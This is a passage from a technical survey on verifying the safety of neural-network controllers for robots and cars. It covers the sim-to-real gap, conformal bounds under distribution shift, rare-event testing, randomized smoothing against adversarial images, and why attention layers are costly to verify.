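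Checking a proof's assumption about the camera can take as many real runs as testing the policy directly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the assumption fails in at most 0.1 percent of runs takes 2,995 runs in which it never fails. The same number of runs without a crash would show, with the same confidence and no proof, that the crash rate is at most 0.1 percent. The proof helps if the assumption is easier to check than the policy is to test. For example, a human driver can record images while approaching an obstacle, so no one has to trust an untested policy to brake, and engineers can reuse the recordings for several controllers.

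### Verified controllers on real hardware

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on a small racing car in a hallway. The car steers by a laser scanner instead of a camera. Because the walls are straight, simple geometry gives each distance reading from the car's position, much as the pinhole equations give the image of a runway. They tried to prove that the car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide. The verifier could handle networks that read about 40 laser rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

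Shiny surfaces can reflect a laser ray away and produce a wrong distance reading, which the model didn't include. When all such surfaces were covered, the real car drove safely about 90 percent of the time, and faulty readings caused the remaining crashes. It crashed more often in the unmodified hallway. Since a verified controller never fails within the model, *a* must have been around 10 percent even in a hallway prepared to match the model. When Ivanov and colleagues added similar faults to the simulation, the simulated car crashed too, and they couldn't train a controller that tolerated the faults.

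Engineers can also measure the gap first and widen the model to allow for it. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applied this method to wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, and reported four successful hardware runs for each. Four successes in four runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Testing whether a model still fits

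*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao and colleagues, aims to measure how well a model fits a new environment. The model is an *interval Markov decision process*, which lists the system's possible states and the transitions between them, but gives a range for each probability instead of a single number. Where the model allows several next states without giving their probabilities, the analysis assumes the worst one.

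They built such a model for Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The controller receives this estimate and the car's true velocity. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles. In each tile, collect 100 images and count how often the estimation error falls in each of 11 ranges.
2. Turn each count into a Clopper-Pearson interval. If all 100 errors in a tile fall in the same range, for instance, the probability of that range lies between 94.1 and 100 percent at the 95 percent setting.
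3. For each tile and error range, run the corners through the controller and the physics, and list the tiles that the car could enter next.
4. Use a model checker, a program that searches such models exhaustively, to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals and transitions allow.

The result was a probability of at least 99.91 percent that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. But this bound holds for starts such as position 0.2 at the top speed of 0.07 per step, with the goal at 0.45. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, a car that starts there reaches the goal in four steps even at full reverse throttle, so the result depends very little on the images the network receives.

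The intervals are also narrower than the theorem requires. The algorithm divides the 5 percent error allowance among the 11 error ranges in a tile, but not among the 1,008 tiles. To cover all the tiles at once, the lower limit in the example would have to drop from 94.1 to 87.8 percent.

To check the model in a new environment, Peper and colleagues count the errors there and use Bayes' rule to work out which error probabilities are plausible. For each tile, the confidence that the model still fits is the share of these plausible probabilities that lie inside its intervals. If the whole model fits with confidence 1 − γ and guarantees success with probability 1 − β, they can claim with confidence 1 − γ that the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Here γ and β correspond to *a* and *b* in the accounting above.

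In the experiments, γ comes from the median confidence over all tiles, because tiles with little data would otherwise lower it. But the theorem requires every tile to fit, and a median allows half of them to fit badly. Even the lowest tile confidence can overstate the confidence that all tiles fit. If two tiles each fit with 90 percent confidence, independently, the confidence that both fit is only 81 percent.

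The Mountain Car data for this check had the same noise level as the original data, so they don't show whether the method detects a change. This was tested in a simpler task, where an agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The median confidence was between 65 and 78 percent in four trials without any change, and it was zero in ten trials with a constant offset added to the estimates. These offsets were large enough to cut the success rate from 100 percent to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller offsets because they couldn't establish whether those environments still fitted the model. The check therefore detects drastic changes, but it may miss one that raises the failure rate from 1 to 5 percent.

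### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

Conformal prediction can also allow for a difference between testing and use. Lindemann and colleagues give a general formula for several measures of distance between distributions. For total variation it simplifies to a small change in the rule for choosing among *n* recorded errors:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\tau) \rceil$$

As before, the bound is the *k*-th smallest recorded error. The new term τ is the largest shift for which the bound must hold. The bound covers 1 − α + τ of the errors under test conditions, and the shift can reduce this share by at most τ, so at least 1 − α remains. This is the earlier sum with *a* = τ and *b* = α − τ.

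The table shows the effect for 999 recorded errors and 95 percent coverage. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution around zero.

| Allowed shift τ | Error used as the bound | Typical width compared with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th largest | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 30th largest | 1.11 |
| 0.04 | 10th largest | 1.31 |
| 0.049 | Largest | 1.68 |
| 0.05 | None | Infinite |

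The bound can widen much more when a network makes rare but large mistakes. Suppose a taxiing network mistakes a painted marking for the centre line in 2 percent of runs. A bound that covers 97 percent of runs can leave out these mistakes, but one that covers 99 percent has to include some of them. Raising τ from 0.02 to 0.04 then widens the bound from the size of an ordinary error to the size of such a mistake.

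The formula doesn't determine how large τ should be. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assume a limit on how far the distribution of whole runs can shift. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) makes the same kind of assumption to extend reachable sets from simulated runs to real ones.

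Estimating τ requires data from actual use. For example, if glare never occurred in calibration, testers would need 299 real runs, all without glare, to show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in at most 1 percent of real runs. If they also recorded the true positions in those runs, they could calibrate on the real errors directly and set τ to zero.

Engineers also don't need to guess if they know exactly how the mix of conditions will change. If 10 percent of test runs took place at night but 30 percent of real runs will, they can weight each night run by 3 and each day run by 0.78. This works only if errors on real nights resemble those on the test nights, and no weighting can represent snow if it never snowed during the test.

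Lindemann and colleagues also describe an adaptive method that widens the bound after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each error within it. The method needs no assumption about the shift, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the long run, so a car could crash before the bound has adapted.

### How far simulated and real success rates differ

Several recent studies measure the gap by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested four large pretrained policies and a language-model agent on a low-cost arm, with 45 matching arrangements of objects. The policies had never trained on real data from that setup. Their ranking was the same in both settings, but each scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. Of the 126 runs that succeeded in simulation, 57 failed on the real robot.

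Hickok suggests treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones, but other simulators underestimate real success. *GSWorld* (2025) lists lower success rates in its photorealistic simulator than in reality for every policy and task, and simulated rates in the reconstructed scenes of *DREAM* (2026) were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) report much larger differences for individual tasks.

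| Source | Policy and task | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | GR00T N1.7, 45 arrangements | 56% | 24% |
| Hickok | Language-model agent, same arrangements | 84% | 64% |
| *GSWorld* | π₀, average of four tasks | 43.5% | 55% |
| *SimFoundry* | π₀, stacking dishes | 34% | 100% |
| *X2Real* | Wall-oss-0.5, placing glasses on a shelf | 0% | 70% |

These studies often summarize their results as a correlation, which can be high even when the real and simulated success rates are far apart. For stacking dishes, three policies succeeded in 100, 100 and 40 percent of real runs, but in 34, 64 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The correlation is still 0.88, because the policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality. That is enough for choosing which policy to try on a robot, but a safety guarantee needs the actual failure rate. *Interactive World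 Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) recommends its learned simulator for choosing policies, although the simulator's scores are slightly too high.

Good agreement on one setup may also fail to carry over to another. In *X2Real*, the correlation is 0.96 for general manipulation tasks but 0.74 when all tasks are included. Hickok cites a study covering three simulators and 1,115 real runs, in which the ranking from SIMPLER, a widely cited simulator, agreed only weakly with the ranking from real runs.

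Because success is an event, the total variation distance is at least the difference between the two success rates. If Hickok's 45 runs are representative, the distance for GR00T N1.7 is at least 0.31. Even a distance of 0.05 is too large for a conformal bound with 95 percent coverage.

The camera accounts for only part of these differences. Hickok attributes much of the gap on one group of tasks to a plastic bin that was lighter in reality than in the simulation, so the robot moved it more easily. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) cites differences in appearance and dynamics, as well as the small number of test runs. A braking car doesn't handle objects, so its physics is easier to model than grasping. The figures show that realistic simulators can be wrong by tens of points, but not how large the error would be for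 a taxiway or a road.

### Similar pixels and similar commands

Most measures of a camera model compare its images with recorded ones pixel by pixel, but the car's motion depends only on the command that the policy computes from them. Pixel error can therefore be a poor guide to the error in the command. Suppose a distant obstacle fills 4 of the 1,024 pixels in a grayscale braking image, and the generator omits it, changing those pixels by 0.5. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03, lower than the best score in the earlier comparison of generators, yet the policy receives an image of an empty road. If the generator instead makes the whole image too bright by 0.1, the error is three times as large, but a controller that first adjusts every image to the same average brightness gives exactly the same command.

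For transfer, then, the relevant quantity is how far the real command is from those that the proof covers. Let *o*ₜ be the real image at step *t* and *s*ₜ the true state. The largest disagreement in a run is

$$D = \max_t \; \min_{z \in Z} \big|\, C(o_t) - C(G(s_t, z)) \,\big|$$

where *C* is the controller, *G* the generator and *Z* the range of latents in the proof. Suppose the proof allows every command to differ by up to η from those on generated images. If *D* is at most η and the physics model is correct, the real car's next state is always among the states that the proof covers, however different the pixels look. In this case *a* is the probability that *D* exceeds η.

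The allowance has to be small enough for the proof to succeed. In the earlier example, the car is 27 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 0.93 throughout, instead of 1, still stops the car in time, with 2 centimetres to spare, but braking at 0.92 does not. If the generated images always lead to full braking, the proof can therefore allow a disagreement of 0.07 but not 0.08.

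An average disagreement doesn't provide such a limit. An average of 0.01 could mean that every command is off by 0.01, or that 1 percent of commands are off by 1, the difference between full braking and none. We can conclude from the average only that at most one command in seven is off by more than 0.07. Akinwande and colleagues compare the distances that the perception network estimates from generated frames and from held-out frames, but the held-out frames come from a driving simulator, not a real camera. The comparison also shows only the median and the middle half of the values, which may leave out the frames most likely to cause a crash.

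Pixel scores are still useful because they don't depend on the policy, whereas agreement in commands has to be measured again whenever the policy changes. A new policy may react to a flaw in the images that didn't affect the old one.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would measure *D* and count crashes in the same real runs. Engineers could use a small camera-driven car, a soft obstacle and an external tracking system that records the car's true state. They would fix the policy, the generator, the proof and its allowance η before the test. They would derive a crash-rate bound from sampled runs at a first site, then take the car to several new sites, in weather and light chosen in advance.

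With 299 runs at each site and no run in which *D* exceeds η, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that *a* is at most 1 percent there. That is about an hour of driving per site, plus the time to reset the car. The possible results have different implications:

- If *D* stays within the allowance at the new sites and the car doesn't crash, the proof has carried over.
- If *D* often exceeds the allowance but the crash rate stays within the sampled bound, sampling gives the more useful guarantee, because the proof depends on an assumption that is false but mostly harmless.
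- If the crash rate rises above the sampled bound and *D* also exceeds the allowance, neither guarantee carries over, and each new site needs its own data.
- If the car crashes in a run where *D* stayed within the allowance, the physics model or the measurement of the state is wrong.

Each existing experiment lacks part of this test. Ivanov and colleagues had a proof and tested a real car, but did not use a camera. Hickok used cameras and matched runs, but without a proof. Ma and colleagues had a guarantee and tested a small camera-guided car, but did not report any measured image error.

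## Whether a high probability of safety is enough

Whether a braking policy is safe enough depends partly on how often people use it. Suppose the policy crashes in at most one run in 1,000, and conditions in use match those in the test. If 10,000 cars each approach a stationary obstacle 20 times a day, they could average up to 200 crashes a day. With a bound of one in a million, they could still average one crash every five days.

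It also matters whether the crashes are spread out or happen together. A good average can hide a condition in which the policy always fails, as with the distant starts described earlier. If that condition is a fog that covers the city one day in 1,000, all the crashes happen on the same day. A bound on the average is also guaranteed only if nobody is choosing the images the policy sees.

### Chance and choice

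The toy controller described earlier adds up 128 pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose every pixel changes by 0.02, up or down, and a shift of 0.2 in the command causes a crash. For a crash to happen, at least 114 of the 128 changes must push the command in the harmful direction. If the directions are random, the chance of this is about 6 in 10²¹. Ten thousand cameras, each recording 20 images a second, would produce such an image about once in 27 million years. This low probability is a strong guarantee against sensor noise, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the weights and can alter the image, because that person can choose the direction of every change and needs only one attempt.

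Real controllers show the same gap. In the taxiing tests by Julian and colleagues, deliberately chosen disturbances took the aircraft off the taxiway when random ones of the same size did not. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that play simple games, limiting the total change to their observations over a run. The attacks worked on undefended agents. A pole-balancing agent that used its last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest, probably because the extra inputs made its network more complex.

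The argument against worst-case analysis is that it may reject a system because of images that never occur. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, object that a single bad input, perhaps differing from a good one in just one pixel, makes an exact verifier reject the whole region around it, just as it would if a large part of the region were unsafe. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, similarly object that reachability analysis marks a system as unsafe even if it is extremely unlikely to reach an unsafe state.

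They don't conclude that simulation is enough, however. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which read a few numbers instead of images, they treat the network's decisions as worst-case and the physics as random. A verifier lists the set *A*_c of actions that the network could choose somewhere in cell *c*. The probability of reaching an unsafe state from that cell is then at most

$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\,\Pr(c')$$

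where *T* is the probability of moving to cell *c*′ after action *a*. In their illustration, an agent on slippery ground moves in its chosen direction 70 percent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 percent of the time. If there is a pit immediately to the right and the verifier can't rule out either "up" or "right", the analysis assumes "right" and counts a 70 percent chance of falling in.

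The semi-probabilistic method of Ma and colleagues makes a similar division for cameras, with random starts and worst-case images.

### Estimating one-in-a-million failures

Even without an opponent, someone has to show that failures are as rare as required. Using the zero-failure bound to show that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Estimating such a rate to within about 10 percent takes around 100 million runs, about 100 of which would crash.

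*Importance sampling* reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of conditions *x* and *q*(*x*) the probability in the simulation, the estimate from *N* runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a car crashes only when fog and a sensor fault coincide, and each independently affects one run in 1,000. A tester simulates each of them in half of the runs, so a quarter of the runs crash. To correct for the inflated rates, the tester weights each crash by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. The average over all runs is then one in a million, which is the true crash rate. About 300 of these runs give the same precision as 100 million runs at the real rates.

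The correction becomes unstable when the simulation changes the probabilities at every step, because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per step grows to about 7 billion over the 238 steps of a braking run, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, without changing the probabilities. For the braking car, the spare distance is a useful measure of progress towards a crash. It is how far short of the obstacle the car would stop if it braked fully from now on. It can only shrink during a run, and once it falls below zero, a crash is unavoidable.

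Suppose the tester sets six thresholds, the last of them zero, and a run that has passed one threshold has a one-in-ten chance of passing the next. The procedure is:

1. Simulate 5,400 runs. About 540 pass the first threshold, and the simulator saves the state of each at that moment.
2. Make ten copies of each saved state and continue them with fresh camera noise. About 540 of these 5,400 copies pass the second threshold.
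3. Repeat until the sixth threshold, then multiply the six observed fractions.

Multiplying the estimates from the six stages gives about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the errors in the stages are independent, the overall error is about 10 percent after 32,400 simulations. Plain sampling would need about 3,000 times as many simulations for the same error. Marzari and colleagues note that Stefan Webb and colleagues applied this method, multilevel splitting, to the robustness of neural networks in 2018.

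Both methods can miss a type of failure that the tester didn't anticipate. Suppose low sun also occurs in one run in 100,000 and makes the car crash regardless of the camera noise. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But the tester draws the sun's position only at the start of each run, so there is a 5 percent chance that any of the 5,400 initial runs includes low sun. In the other 95 percent of cases, the procedure returns about one in a million, and the tester can't detect the error from the results. Importance sampling also underestimates the failure rate if the simulation concentrates on fog and sensor faults and rarely or never includes low sun.

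These methods are therefore best at measuring a danger that engineers already know about. Adaptive stress testing can help to find others.

### A guarantee from added noise

*Randomized smoothing* relies on samples but still protects against an opponent. The designer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel before the image reaches the network. If the network chooses between options such as "brake" and "don't brake", the smoothed answer is the option it chooses most often over many noisy copies of the image.

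Suppose "brake" has probability *p* for a given image, and an opponent changes the image by an amount of size *r*. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, also called the L2 norm. To find out how far *p* can fall, consider the network for which the opponent's change does the most damage. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this network brakes exactly when the noise in the direction of the opponent's change is below some threshold. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For the network to brake with probability *p*, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The opponent's change uses up *r* of this, so the probability of braking falls to

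$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Brake" remains the most common answer as long as this is above ½, which is the case for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is about 0.58. On an 84-by-84-pixel image, changing every pixel by an amount *c* gives a total size of 84*c*, so *R* covers a uniform change of 0.0069, or just under 2 of 255 grey levels. If the opponent changes only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, *R* covers a change of about 15 grey levels. A painted marking on that patch, 0.3 brighter than the asphalt, is a change of size 3, about five times *R*. The added noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which makes the network's input images very grainy.

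A tester has to estimate *p* from noisy copies. Showing with 99.9 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies that all give the same answer. Raising that bound to 0.9999 takes about 69,000 such copies, and *R* rises only to 0.93.

The probabilities here concern noise that the designer adds, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often fog or glare occurs. It covers every change smaller than *R*, including changes chosen by an opponent. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was provably correct for 49 percent of images under any change smaller than 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

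Smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel gives a guarantee only for this kind of limit on the total change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, but have also found negative results about the method.

### From one image to a whole run

An opponent can alter many images during a run. The opponent can also watch what the policy does and adapt, so later changes may depend on the noise in earlier images. The proof for a single image doesn't cover this.

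Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't help the opponent in the worst case. They limit the total change over the run to *B*, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes in all images. In *policy smoothing*, the policy adds fresh noise to each image and acts on the result, which takes almost no extra computing time. If a run succeeds with probability *p* without an opponent, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

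$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The policy doesn't have to choose the same action as before at every step. In the video game Pong, for instance, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away.

Setting this expression to ½ gives the radius *R* again, but a 50 percent chance of success is a weak safety guarantee. The table shows the bound for a policy that succeeds in 99.9 percent of runs without an opponent, with σ = 0.25.

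| Total change *B* | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% |
| 0.50 | 86.2% |
| 0.77 | 50% |

Keeping the failure rate below 1 percent requires *B* to stay below about 0.19. Spread evenly over 100 images of 84 by 84 pixels, a *B* of 0.19 is 0.06 of a grey level per pixel. Kumar and colleagues construct a task and a policy for which the bound is exact, so it can't be improved without further assumptions, which for a car would have to come from knowledge of the car.

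They tested the method on two Atari games with 84-by-84-pixel images and on two control tasks with a few numerical inputs, using 10,000 runs to compute each bound. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically about 100 steps, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under attack. The same was true for pole balancing. For a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 goals, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. It accounts for the possibility that a single early change ruins every later round, even though one round of Pong has little effect on the next.

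Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the change to each image separately instead of the total over a run. They smooth a network that estimates the value of each action, then calculate how much an image can change before a different action comes out on top. With the values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

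where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions. If these are 0.9 and 0.6 and σ is 0.25, *r* is about 0.13. More noise increases σ but also tends to bring the two values closer together, so there is a best noise level in between. CROP also provides lower bounds on the score for a whole run.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments. The ranking of the methods depended on the environment, and RadialRL gave the strongest guarantees in the Atari game Freeway. In Pong, the safe radius rose and fell periodically during play, so developers can see where a policy most needs improvement. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed computing the bound on the average score directly by optimisation.

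These results are five years old and come from small networks playing simple games. They show that a guarantee for a whole run under attack is possible, but the permitted changes are tiny.

### Sampling inside a proof

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli use sampling to tighten the bounds in an ordinary neural-network proof. Linear relaxation requires a range for the input of every hidden node, and a wide range at an early node loosens all the bounds computed from it. Their method, PT-LiRPA, passes random inputs from the allowed set through the network and uses the smallest and largest values recorded at each node to set that node's range. The table shows the effect for a toy network with two inputs and four hidden nodes.

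| Method | Lower bound on output | Upper bound on output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −33.0 | 18.9 |
| Interval propagation | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42.0 | 24.3 |
| PT-LiRPA, sampled ranges | −34.4 | 24.2 |
| PT-LiRPA, sampled ranges plus a margin | −34.9 | 24.3 |

Without a margin, the guarantee is that the bounds hold for at least a chosen share of the inputs, such as 99.9 percent, with a stated confidence. An opponent can simply pick an input from the remaining 0.1 percent. The margin is meant to extend the guarantee to every input. For the lower end of a node's range, it is

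$$\frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a} - 1}$$

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the two smallest sampled values, *p* is the permitted chance of error, and *a* is an estimate of how quickly the samples thin out towards the minimum. If the network has *m* nodes, all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2*mp*.

The method settled several questions about image classifiers that α,β-CROWN, a leading exact verifier, left open within the time limit.

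| Benchmark | Method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven brightness, 72 questions | α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 2 | 1,554 s |
| | With PT-LiRPA | 71 | 1 | 0 | 409 s |
| Small photographs, 24 questions | α,β-CROWN | 15 | 3 | 6 | 1,430 s |
| | With PT-LiRPA | 21 | 3 | 0 | 426 s |

Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99 percent confidence for these verdicts. However, the margin is extrapolated from the sampled values, and random samples rarely come near the extremes when there are many pixels. If every pixel of the 128-pixel toy controller varies at random by up to 0.02, the largest shift among 350,000 samples is typically about 0.06, while the true maximum is 0.256. The brightness benchmark has only 16 inputs, so its two extra verdicts are more convincing than the six for photographs, which have over 9,000 inputs. Even in the two-input example, the upper limit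 estimated directly for the output was 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89, though the final bound was still correct because the linear relaxation added some slack.

With 350,000 samples, the average margin was about 8 percent of the sampled value, but that was for *p* = 0.01 at each node. In a network with 1,000 nodes, 2*mp* is then 20, so the formula gives no guarantee. Reaching 99 percent confidence requires a *p* of 5 in a million, which makes the margin about 2,000 times as wide. Marzari and colleagues state that their later experiments satisfy the 99 percent condition, but they don't report the margins.

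According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, PT-LiRPA also checks only one decision at a time, not a whole run.

### Which standard for which use

A bound on the average failure rate is enough when failures do little harm and nobody has a reason to cause them. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parts in a closed warehouse to drop one in 1,000. Such a bound is also enough for developers who only want to know which of two policies is better.

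A fleet of cars on public roads needs separate bounds for conditions such as fog and low sun, because these affect many cars at once. The permitted failure rate has to account for the total number of runs. Rare-event estimation can reduce the testing needed to show that a known danger is rare enough. A worst-case proof over pixel noise is less useful here, because a policy may fail it on noise patterns that no camera will produce.

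Where strangers can alter the scene or the camera signal, developers need a worst-case guarantee that covers the changes a person could actually make. An attacker who finds one effective change can use it against every car with the same network. Smoothing covers only very small changes to the signal, and a sticker or a bright lamp alters some pixels by far more. For now, a second sensor that these changes don't affect probably protects against them better than any certificate for the camera.

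Engineers could test the claim that worst-case proofs fail because of images that never occur. They would collect the images on which a proof failed, define in advance what counts as a similar image, and search recorded approaches for matches. If 3 million independent approaches contained none, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that such images occur in at most one approach in a million. If they found matches, they would have learned from the failed proof of a danger that ordinary testing had missed.

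To test whether a probabilistic guarantee is useful against opponents, a team could take a policy that has passed a test for 99.9 percent safety and try to make it crash on a closed track, using only changes to the scene from a list agreed beforehand. If the crash rate stayed near 0.1 percent despite a serious effort, the bound on the average crash rate would be more informative about attacks than the theory guarantees. If the team could cause a crash whenever it wanted, the developers would need a guarantee that covers every change on the list before using the policy where strangers could alter the scene.

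## What computation buys, and whether any method reaches large robot policies

Many robot policies are far too large for the closed-loop proofs described so far. More computing time slightly increases the size of policy that can be verified, and accepting a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one can increase it much more.

### The same question at four prices

VCAS is a small network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It takes a few numbers as input, not images. Marzari and colleagues compare four tools that search for every input that makes the network give unsafe advice, whereas an ordinary verifier stops at the first one it finds.

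| Tool | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

Exact enumeration took an hour and 46 minutes to describe the whole unsafe region as a collection of flat-sided pieces. PREMAP, which approximates the region with linear bounds, took about a 500th of that time. It reports only unsafe inputs, but it missed 9.2 percent of the region. RF-ProVe, which relies on sampled inputs, was 43 times faster than PREMAP and missed about as much, but 0.06 percent of the region it reported as unsafe was safe.

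An engineer who wants examples for retraining can tolerate the gaps and the few false reports. But nobody can treat the inputs outside PREMAP's region as safe, because they include the 9.2 percent of unsafe inputs that it missed. To certify safety, the engineer has to search for the safe inputs instead. A gap then only leaves some safe inputs uncertified, but an error of 0.06 percent means the certificate includes some unsafe ones.

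The advantage of sampling was smaller on other control tasks. On a simulated lunar lander, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and PREMAP took 85, and each found about three-quarters of the region. On the Dubin's rejoin task, RF-ProVe found 90 percent of the region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 79 percent in 656 seconds. All these figures come from an earlier paper by Marzari's group, which developed both sampling tools.

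### Splitting and sampling

Exact enumeration is harder than finding one unsafe input because it requires counting all the unsafe inputs, not just deciding whether one exists. For tools that split the input space into boxes, the number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

For a single box, sampling avoids this growth. If 1,838 random points include no violation, the clean-record formula gives 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the box is unsafe, whether the box has 4 dimensions or 4,000. But a sampling tool has to find boxes that lie almost entirely inside the region, and it needs many of them when the region has an irregular edge. This may be why both sampling tools took less than a second on VCAS but more than a minute on Dubin's rejoin.

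The 0.5 percent is also a share of the volume, not of the situations the policy will meet. With many inputs, a tiny share of the volume can contain every image an opponent needs, as in the 128-pixel example. All four tools analyse one decision at a time, so even a perfect answer doesn't cover what happens over a whole run.

### What an attention layer costs

Large robot policies usually contain *attention* layers, which combine information from different parts of an image or instruction. Akinwande and colleagues measured how much harder these layers make verification. On the colour version of the braking task, they ran the verifier for about 10 GPU-hours on each of three perception networks, starting each run with the same block of 100 cells.

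| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Time per verified cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.38 m |
| Attention, as released | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 min | 0.17 m |

The first two networks are similar in size and accuracy, so most of the difference between them comes from attention. The released network is 15 times larger than the small attention network and takes five times as long per cell, but its distance estimates are more than twice as accurate. A team that requires a proof may therefore end up with a car that estimates distances less accurately.

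The table probably understates the gap. Akinwande and colleagues began with the cells that leave the most room to stop, so the ten they checked for the released network were among the easier ones. For the convolutional network, they finished the whole block and went on to cells outside it. At 58 minutes each, checking the roughly 6,500 cells without a known crash would take about 6,300 GPU-hours for the released network, even if none were harder than the first ten.

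To see why attention is hard to bound, consider how one part of an image collects information from the others. Leaving out a scaling constant, the layer computes

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i w_i\,v_i.$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the information from part *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ determines how much of it enters the result *y*. The weight depends on how well *q*, computed from the receiving part, matches *k*ᵢ, computed from part *i*. If the image is uncertain, *q*, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are all uncertain, and the formula multiplies them together.

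Suppose two parts of an image both indicate that the obstacle is 10 metres away. The matches are uncertain, so each part's weight could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, so the weighted average is exactly 10 metres. An analysis that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint and gets a range of 5.4 to 14.6 metres. Tighter methods partly preserve the constraint, but bounding the exponentials, the division and the products still makes the range somewhat too wide at each step.

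Splitting helps less here than with ReLU nodes, which become exactly linear once split. The formula for the weights stays curved however narrow the range, so splitting can reduce the excess but never remove it. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of parts, so an image cut into 256 patches produces 65,536 weights each time the layer compares the patches.

Many of these networks also use layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the input. Verifiers bound this division loosely, so Akinwande and colleagues built their image generator with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed linear operation after training. They call efficient bounds for attention an open problem. Marzari and colleagues agree, and add that existing methods also struggle to represent the histories of varying length that transformers, which are built from attention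 layers, can read.

Bounds from sampled runs avoid all of this, because the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the policy. But such a bound doesn't help the robot decide whether its next action is dangerous. Several groups have therefore looked for guarantees about individual actions that don't require a proof about the whole network.

### How far a shifted camera can move the arm

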